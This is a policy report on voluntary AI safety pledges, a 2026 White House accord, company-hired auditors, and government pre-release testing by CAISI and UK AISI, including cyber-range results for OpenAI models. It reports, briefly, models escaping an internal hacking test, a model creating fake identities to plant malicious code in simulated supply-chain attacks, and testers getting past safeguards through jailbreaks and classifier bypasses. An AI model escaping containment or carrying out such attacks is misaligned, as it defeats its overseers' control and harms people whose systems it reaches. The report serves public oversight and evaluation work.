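Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company with the median score could triple it, to 54 percent, by matching the best of the twelve on every criterion.

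The median score on the governance criteria, which include transparency, audits and board oversight, was 20 percent. The imaginary company would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit, a team inside the company that checks whether it follows its own rules.

Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Such wording would make a promise to warn others almost meaningless. Suppose a company promises to inform governments and other developers of serious dangers "as appropriate", then finds that its new model can help with a weapon. It could decide that a warning before launch would not be appropriate and tell nobody, without breaking its promise. A firmer promise would name the test result that triggers a warning, the agency that receives it and the number of days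 allowed.

Several developers also measured their own risk against that of competitors. If company A accepts as much risk as B already creates, and B then does the same with A's next model, both can gradually become less careful without breaking their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened in later versions, without a clear justification.

These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Aviation and nuclear power are also demanding standards for comparison, since those industries had decades to learn from accidents. Still, regulators and journalists need definite commitments if they want to hold a company to its word.

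### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026, after AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests that summer. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day making it the federal government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

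Only five of the 16 companies that made the earlier commitments signed the 2026 accord, and SpaceX was the only newcomer. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign. Both develop models and also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. All the accord's signatories are from the United States, whereas the Seoul promises included Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China.

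Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. The first is internal controls, the technical measures and rules that limit what a model can do and who can use it. The second is a team inside the company that monitors model safety. The third is an external auditor hired by the company. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that reviews whether the company has complied.

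In an invented example of how the layers could work together, a developer is about to test how well an unreleased model can hack. As one control, it keeps the test computers disconnected from the internet. The internal team is supposed to inspect the computers before each test. At the end of the year, the auditor picks 20 tests and finds that 3 went ahead without an inspection. The board committee reads the auditor's report and asks managers to explain. If the explanation is poor, the committee can press for changes or take the matter to the full board.

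More layers of review catch more faults, as long as they don't all depend on the same information. If the internal team, the auditor and the committee each missed one fault in five, independently of the others, all three would miss fewer than one fault in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if the auditor and the committee see only the internal team's records, and one fault in ten never gets into those records, all three will miss at least 10 percent of faults. To catch the unrecorded faults, the auditor needs its own access to the computers and the staff.

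In the example, information about the missed inspections is passed up through the company but not to anyone outside it. None of the accord's four layers involves telling governments, rivals or the public about a danger. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The deadlines of December 2026

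The accord originally had no dates. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force met the six companies on December 3, and that evening the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

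| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent board members, which checks whether the company has kept its promises |

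The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. On January 1, a reporter can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no. The 2023 language about "working toward" information sharing can't be checked so simply.

However, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on December 31 has met the deadline even if the audit takes two years, and it may have released several more models by then. An audit of one model's safeguards would then come too late to affect that model's release. The promise about the board committee is even weaker, because a company only has to "aim" to hold a meeting.

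The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for it to check. Because those standards are internal, a company could write undemanding ones and pass its audit easily. The low scores for safety frameworks are a reason to worry about this. Companies may also hire the auditor before the independent committee has met, in which case managers will probably have made the choice.

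The list includes no promise to publish an auditor's findings or even to name the auditor. Companies have to announce their plans for safety controls, but outsiders may never learn whether an auditor thought the controls worked.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and publicly verifiable. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments because it includes dates, but it still applies the same promises to Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, as to companies that run chatbots. It is only slightly easier for the public to verify. The table compares the two.

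| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies that signed** | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| **Information for governments** | Promised vaguely, shown by 2 companies | Not among the four layers |
| **Information for other developers** | Promised vaguely, shown by 9 companies | Not among the four layers |
| **Information for the public** | Models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Plans for safety controls |
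| **Who checks** | Nobody assigned | An auditor that the company hires, and a board committee |
| **Deadlines** | None | December 31 and January 31 |
| **Who could refuse** | Any company | Any company |
| **Penalty for breaking a promise** | None | None |

### Pledges as a substitute for law, or a draft of it

Companies can make pledges much faster than legislatures can pass laws. On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on November 3.

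One objection does not show that most senators opposed the bill, but the wider effort was also in trouble. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early the same day that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. The companies, meanwhile, had signed an accord whose first deadlines would fall 93 days later. Some of that speed came from leaving out the difficult parts, and agreeing on dates took 65 of the 93 days.

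The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so it's hard to blame the accord for their failure. It may matter more for whether senators try again, since opponents of a law could point to the companies' promises instead. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

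Defenders of pledges also argue that companies know best what is practical, and can try different methods before a government requires one. This is a good argument where nobody yet knows which safeguards work. But others can learn from these trials only if companies publish the results or share them privately. The 2023 commitments also made little use of the companies' expertise. For example, companies agreed to red-team their models but didn't specify how much testing is enough.

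Experience since the Seoul summit better supports the idea that a pledge can become a draft for law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to European regulators. In both places, lawmakers could build on a kind of document that companies were already writing. The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine.

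But a law based on a company's own promises can be only as strict as those promises. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can never consider one and still comply. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The law also gives companies a new reason to be vague, because they can now be fined for breaking a precise promise but probably not a vague one. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting minimum standards themselves, but they would then have to settle the questions that the pledges left open.

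### Promises without a penalty

In the invented payoff table from the first section, a company gains 2, or $200 million, by releasing a model without full testing. A pledge adds no fine, so a company motivated only by profit will keep it only if the expected damage to its reputation from breaking it exceeds that gain. If outsiders discover one broken pledge in five, the damage from being found out must exceed $1 billion. If the pledge is easier to check and they discover four in five, the damage only has to exceed $250 million.

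American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a regulator could perhaps act against a company that publicized a promise it never intended to keep. Deception would be difficult to prove for most of the 2023 commitments, because they are too vague for anyone to tell clearly whether a company broke them. It would be easier to prove if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor.

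Neither administration assigned an independent body to enforce its pledges. The Biden administration created no mechanism for monitoring the 2023 commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. The Trump administration has a task force that meets with the companies and sets dates. But the 2026 accord is nonbinding, and officials who have presented it as an achievement may be reluctant to announce that a company has ignored it.

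Pledges can still help companies that want to be careful but fear that their rivals won't be. The leaders of six competitors have now publicly said they will accept outside checks, and each can see whether the others do so, which makes cooperation easier. How much the accord helps these companies depends largely on the auditors.

### Who audits the auditors

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and so presumably chooses and pays it. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, called this problem a giant loophole in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors.

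Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay the accountants who audit their books. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress added several protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. The auditor may not sell the client certain other services, such as designing its accounting systems. A separate oversight board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Investors can also read the auditor's opinion.

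The accord's board committees could do the first of these jobs, if companies let them choose the auditors. None of the December deadlines covers anything like the other three. AI auditors also have a harder task than accountants, who have detailed rules for recording a sale or a debt. AI auditors have no equally settled rules for how much testing makes a model safe to release.

A lenient auditor can make an audit worthless to competitors as well as to the public. In the second version of the payoff table, company A tests its model only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to test. Suppose A starts out 50 percent confident in B and then hears that B has passed its audit. The auditor passes every company that tests properly, and also passes a share *f* of those that don't. The probability that B really tests is now:

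0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *f*)

If the auditor passes everyone, *f* is 1 and A's confidence stays at 50 percent, so A rushes. If the auditor passes one careless company in ten, A's confidence rises to 91 percent and A tests. A rushes if the auditor passes more than half of careless companies and tests if it passes fewer. A also has to know how strict the auditor is and what it found, so even an excellent audit has no effect on A if B keeps the result secret.

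Several changes would make auditors less dependent on their clients. The companies could pay into a common fund from which someone else appoints the auditors, or a government body could license auditors and inspect their work. Auditors could also be required to report serious failures to a regulator when managers refuse to fix them. Under the deadlines published in December, a company could hire an auditor, receive a damning report and release the model anyway, without telling anyone outside the company what the report said.

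## Government testing of models before release in the United States and Britain

Government testing centres examine the model itself and work for the public, unlike the auditors in the 2026 accord, whom companies hire to check their controls. The American centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British government set up UK AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Neither centre can stop a release or make a company hand over a model, so both depend on the company's agreement.

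### How a testing agreement works

The developer signs an agreement with the testing centre that covers its future models, so the two sides don't have to negotiate a new one before every launch. CAISI's agreements provide for tests before and after a model's public release, and for other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards or none. If the finished product refused a request to break into a computer, testers would learn that the safeguards had worked that time, but not whether the model was capable of the task. They need to know this because a user may later find a way past the safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights can remove them. Testers also need the finished version to find out how well the safeguards hold.

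SecureBio (2026), a private tester, describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* how it used several versions of OpenAI's model to assess whether the model could help someone misuse biology. Some versions had all the safeguards that customers would get. In another, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, leaving only the model's own refusals. One version had neither protection. By comparing them, SecureBio could tell which layer had stopped a dangerous request.

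CAISI's staff run the tests, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies who regularly give feedback. It may take a weapons specialist, rather than a computer scientist, to see that a model's plausible recipe for a toxin would fail. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret information that companies don't have.

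The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides how to respond. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". Developers can also retry reported attacks on later models, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. These reruns show whether an old weakness has come back, but they can't reveal a new one.

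Nothing in NIST's announcement commits CAISI or a developer to publishing results.

### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed one by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Musk was then also leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, which threatened CAISI. Most of the centre's employees were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. Axios attributed the centre's survival partly to pushback from Congress and partly to support from the technology industry. The companies that CAISI tests had therefore helped to keep it open, which is a little uncomfortable because it is supposed to judge their products.

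On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In the announcement, CAISI didn't specify which terms had changed. It listed "the state of international AI competition" among the subjects the agreements should help the government understand, so officials want to use the tests for more than assessing safety.

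The companies had a reason to cooperate that spring. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering an order requiring the government to clear new models before release. A company that already lets officials test its models can argue that it doesn't need a compulsory scheme.

Companies decided separately whether to sign a testing agreement and whether to sign the accord of September 2026. Microsoft had an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta signed the accord, but the May announcement did not mention a testing agreement with Meta.

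By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, or about two a month since August 2024. It's hard to conclude much from this figure except that CAISI was busy. An evaluation could mean a day of standard questions or several weeks of attacks by specialists. NIST did not say which models were evaluated, how many of the evaluations took place before release, or how often a developer changed something as a result.

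### Weaknesses that testers found and developers fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two centres in more detail. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports.

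Anthropic let both centres attack successive versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The centres found several weaknesses, one serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. The testers had access over a long period and could build on what they had already learned. Anthropic thought this was more effective than a single round of testing.

The difference between the two repairs matters for release decisions because engineers can often fix an ordinary software flaw in a day, while a weakness in how a model or its classifiers respond to people may have no single line of code to correct. A developer that learns of such a weakness just before a launch may not have time to deal with it properly. Both accounts also came from the companies themselves, which would be less likely to report slow or failed repairs.

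SecureBio says it received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although comparable versions of earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused. OpenAI provided updated versions on November 6. After SecureBio's report, an updated version refused every request in the test.

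Customers would probably not have noticed this weakness, since the versions with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. But if somebody had found a way past the classifiers, the model itself would have offered little protection. The weakness also shows why developers need to have each new version tested, since the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost a protection that its predecessor had. The perfect score after the repair is harder to interpret, because a model can learn to refuse the questions in a particular test and still answer similar ones. New questions would provide better evidence that the repair worked.

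### UK AISI's hardest simulated network

UK AISI tested the same model on hacking that November. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitated a small company with weak defences. UK AISI had left a route into that network for models to find.

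UK AISI's next ranges were harder. One of them, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI planted no attack route in it and followed many standard defensive practices. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time.

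Three OpenAI models then attempted it, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Failed every attempt | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs |
| **Median time to succeed** | None | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| **Median cost** | None | $429 | $168 |

A fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used those figures, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it was faster.

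How the models got in also surprised the testers. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automatic defences but no security team to respond to an intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A mistake in UK AISI's setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to start some runs outside the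 network and others inside it, so that it can test breaking in separately from what follows.

The models had no internet access during the test. This was a sensible precaution because OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal hacking test that summer while running with reduced safeguards.

UK AISI ran other tests on these models besides Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes simulations in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and added malicious code to imitation open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that many other programs rely on. The 29.2 percent figure depends heavily on which situations the testers simulated, so it doesn't predict how often the model would do this for ordinary users.

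### How the result bore on OpenAI's risk rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and rated its hacking ability "Critical" in the system card. UK AISI concluded that its own results supported this rating for both Astra models. One of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests nearly the same ability, although the models may have skipped the start of the attack because of the setup error.

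The system card also rated GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, "Critical". The Sol model that failed on Zero Energy was the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test is not evidence for or against that rating.

Outside testing is useful even when it confirms the company's own assessment, because it helps address the kind of suspicion that OpenAI faced over GPT-2. A government body with no product to sell reached the same view of the Astra models as their developer. A developer has more to gain from rating its model's risks too low than too high, since a low rating could spare it the cost of extra safeguards. Outside tests would be most valuable in such a case.

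The rating did not prevent the release. OpenAI told The Guardian that UK AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Only approved users received a version that refuses fewer security requests. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The Zero Energy runs therefore showed that the models have substantial hacking capabilities for the public version's safeguards to block, but not how well those safeguards block them.

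The dates show how little time there was to act on any finding.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio receives access |
| October 30 | SecureBio sends OpenAI its first findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI sends SecureBio updated versions |
| November 10 to 13 | UK AISI runs the Zero Energy test |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
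| December 1 | UK AISI publishes its results |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its results |

UK AISI finished testing four days before the launch, which left enough time to adjust a filter or restrict a feature but hardly enough to retrain a model. The public did not see the results until two weeks after the launch. Someone deciding on November 17 whether to let the model work on a company's network had OpenAI's rating but not yet the evidence from Zero Energy.

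Publication helped people who defend computer networks. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, which they could do whether or not they used OpenAI's products.

### What a success or a failure can prove

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about its performance on this particular network. If each run has the same chance of success, independently of the others, a model with a 78 percent success rate would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is therefore probably higher than 78 percent. The same calculation gives about 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, so the test can't show that the newer model is more reliable, though it was clearly faster.

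Failures are much weaker evidence. If a model failed all 12 of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent by the same standard. At that rate, an attacker would need between four and five attempts on average to succeed, which would cost less than $800 at $168 an attempt, provided that nobody noticed the failures. A model can also fail because of how it was tested. UK AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

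A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a failed attempt only makes it more likely that the model can't. This is awkward for release decisions, because a developer would most like evidence that its model can't do something dangerous. UK AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" even for the two models that succeeded.

When testing periods are short, a model's failure to complete an attack is even weaker evidence that it can't. Twelve typical runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 185 hours one after another, and the four days of testing lasted only 96, so UK AISI must have run several at once. Running them in parallel allows more runs, but four days is still too short for an attack that takes a model a week. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours. A model half as fast would have needed about 85 of the 96 hours, so a delay could have made a success look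 like a failure.

Expert time limited this testing more than computing costs did. The models solved a range that had taken five months of expert work the first time UK AISI used it, while all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost about $2,000 at the median price. To distinguish between the next few models, range builders now need to work faster than they did for Zero Energy or start with much harder networks. UK AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

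The results also cannot be used to compare companies, because the institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test models from other developers. OpenAI could look more dangerous than its rivals simply because its results were published first.

### The dispute over British access

UK AISI might not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report.

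The administration had made a request, so a company could in principle have refused. But the companies were negotiating the accord with the White House that month, and the government both buys their products and regulates them, so the request would have been difficult to ignore. The reversal seems to have been real, since UK AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra a month later.

A government can have legitimate reasons for wanting its own testers to go first. A model with its safeguards removed is dangerous if stolen, and each additional recipient gives thieves another place to steal it from. The American centre can also use US classified information, and it may want to warn domestic agencies about a weakness before even a friendly foreign government learns of it.

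These reasons support letting the US test first better than they support leaving Britain out. The US could have asked for a two-week head start, for example, with UK AISI testing afterwards. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If UK AISI had lost early access, developers would have lost the better-funded of the two centres just when CAISI had stopped publishing its findings.

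The episode also revealed a weakness in voluntary testing that has little to do with the companies. UK AISI depends on developers in another country, whose government can ask them to stop cooperating. Britain has no comparable group of frontier developers, so it could do little more than try to persuade. Users in Britain and elsewhere were exposed to the same models but had no say in a decision that would have reduced what anyone independent knew about them.

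### CAISI and the White House

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI, the American centre, to pause its public reports on models while they put the president's latest AI order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order created a separate process for covered frontier models, which are those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The National Security Agency has a role in that process. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

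In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI had still not resumed them by early November. A pause of a few weeks while a new policy is introduced is easy to justify, especially if officials haven't yet decided what is secret, but it becomes harder to justify after five months in which developers released several frontier models.

The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. Chris Fall took over, then resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

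In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

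The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Reuters had cited a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official for the October plan, so the two stories have different sources and broadly agree. They may describe the same arrangement at different stages.

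Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, or soften findings that the industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others thought a centre closer to the president might gain influence and perhaps money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from his science advisers.

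The president appoints the commerce secretary, whose instructions shaped the agreements that CAISI renegotiated, so CAISI never had a court's independence. Moving a few officials within the executive branch might therefore change less than the critics fear. The informality is more troubling. Under a formal reporting chain, Congress knows whom to question about a delayed or altered finding, but if staff take informal instructions from a second office, each office can blame the other.

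CAISI's independence from the president's advisers matters most when the government asks outsiders to accept findings on trust. The advisers can use an unpublished test result to prepare agencies for a new kind of attack, and working closely with CAISI helps them do that. But they also promote American AI abroad and praise the companies' voluntary promises. If they announced that CAISI had found a model acceptable, readers without the test results would have to guess how much those other aims had influenced the announcement.

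The Associated Press story contrasted this with car safety. American officials crash cars into walls, measure the effects on dummies, publish the data and set national standards. Buyers can look up a car's results, and manufacturers can't easily hide bad ones. Officials cannot always publish as much about models, because the details of a successful attack could help other attackers. But UK AISI published its success rates, costs and testing conditions for Zero Energy, along with a long technical report, which suggests that a centre can tell the public a good deal about a dangerous ability. CAISI could at least publish a list of the models it has tested.

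### Testing without the power to block a release

In a hypothetical case, a testing centre gets past a model's safeguards in 8 of 10 attempts and tells the developer on a Thursday, before a launch planned for Monday. The developer fixes the two easiest weaknesses over the weekend and launches on time. This doesn't break the testing agreement, which leaves all improvements to the developer's judgement. If the centre doesn't publish its findings, customers won't know that testers found more weaknesses than the developer fixed.

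A centre that published its findings could hurt that launch even without the power to block it, because journalists would ask about the remaining weaknesses and business customers might wait. A centre that could block a release could protect people even if it kept its reasons secret. CAISI now has neither option, so its tests improve a model only to the extent that the developer wants them to, or fears what other parts of government might do with the results.

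UK AISI is in a stronger position because it publishes its results, but it needs companies to keep inviting it, so, like a hired auditor, it has a reason to soften an embarrassing report. Zero Energy offers some reassurance, since UK AISI published results that made OpenAI's models look alarming. But OpenAI had already rated the models "Critical" itself, so the report didn't contradict the company. Publishing a finding that a company had underrated its model's risks would be a better test of the institute's freedom.

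OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and its policy proposals call on governments to support independent assessments. These requests may well be sincere, but they also serve the company's interest. Testing by a respected public body makes OpenAI's safety claims more believable, and if the testing is voluntary, that body can't stop OpenAI from selling a product.

The fixes that OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio describe show that developers act on testers' findings. But most of those fixes were fairly cheap, and SecureBio's finding did not obviously delay a launch. OpenAI gave up a far more expensive product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so on the advice of its own researchers. A government tester who recommended shelving a model would have perhaps four days to persuade the company, using only evidence.

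## Early access for the US government, and the restricted releases of June 2026

In April 2026, five months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic shared it only with selected partners, The Information reported in June. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally good tool. By June, the partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

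The delay had a clearer purpose than the one for GPT-2 in 2019. Unlike the danger of fake text, most software flaws can be fixed, and attackers can't later exploit the ones that vendors fix during the delay. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, and a hospital outside the programme benefited only if a partner happened to fix software that the hospital used.

US officials already had some access to Anthropic's unreleased models through its testing agreement with CAISI. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post from June 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had also worked closely with the government for ten weeks, since about April 21, on the approach behind the president's June order. It listed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies it did not name. It did not say what it had told any of them about Mythos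 Preview, or whether they heard about the model before its release.

### Section 3 of the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Officials had considered a 90-day review period, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, but the final order allows up to 30 days.

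Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access. The section does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role.

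The process starts with the classified test, in which the agencies measure how well models can hack and set the threshold at which one becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Secrecy is reasonable because hostile states could learn from a published threshold what American officials can measure, and a developer could tune its model to score just below it. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't predict whether its next model will be covered. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered.

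The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and sometimes other military officials. A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model, early enough to plan a launch around the answer. The order provides no way to appeal the decision, and its final section states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

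If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials have to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and the company's intellectual property. The developer and the government choose the other partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements about them.

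The section ends with a denial. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gives the government a covered model on October 1 and officials use the full period, partners receive it on October 31. If the partners then need three weeks to repair their systems, the public gets the model on November 21, 51 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit the partners' head start. It also sets no minimum for the government's period, so a developer could offer two days and arguably still be taking part.

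### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline to finish the framework. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The US government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of hacking tasks.

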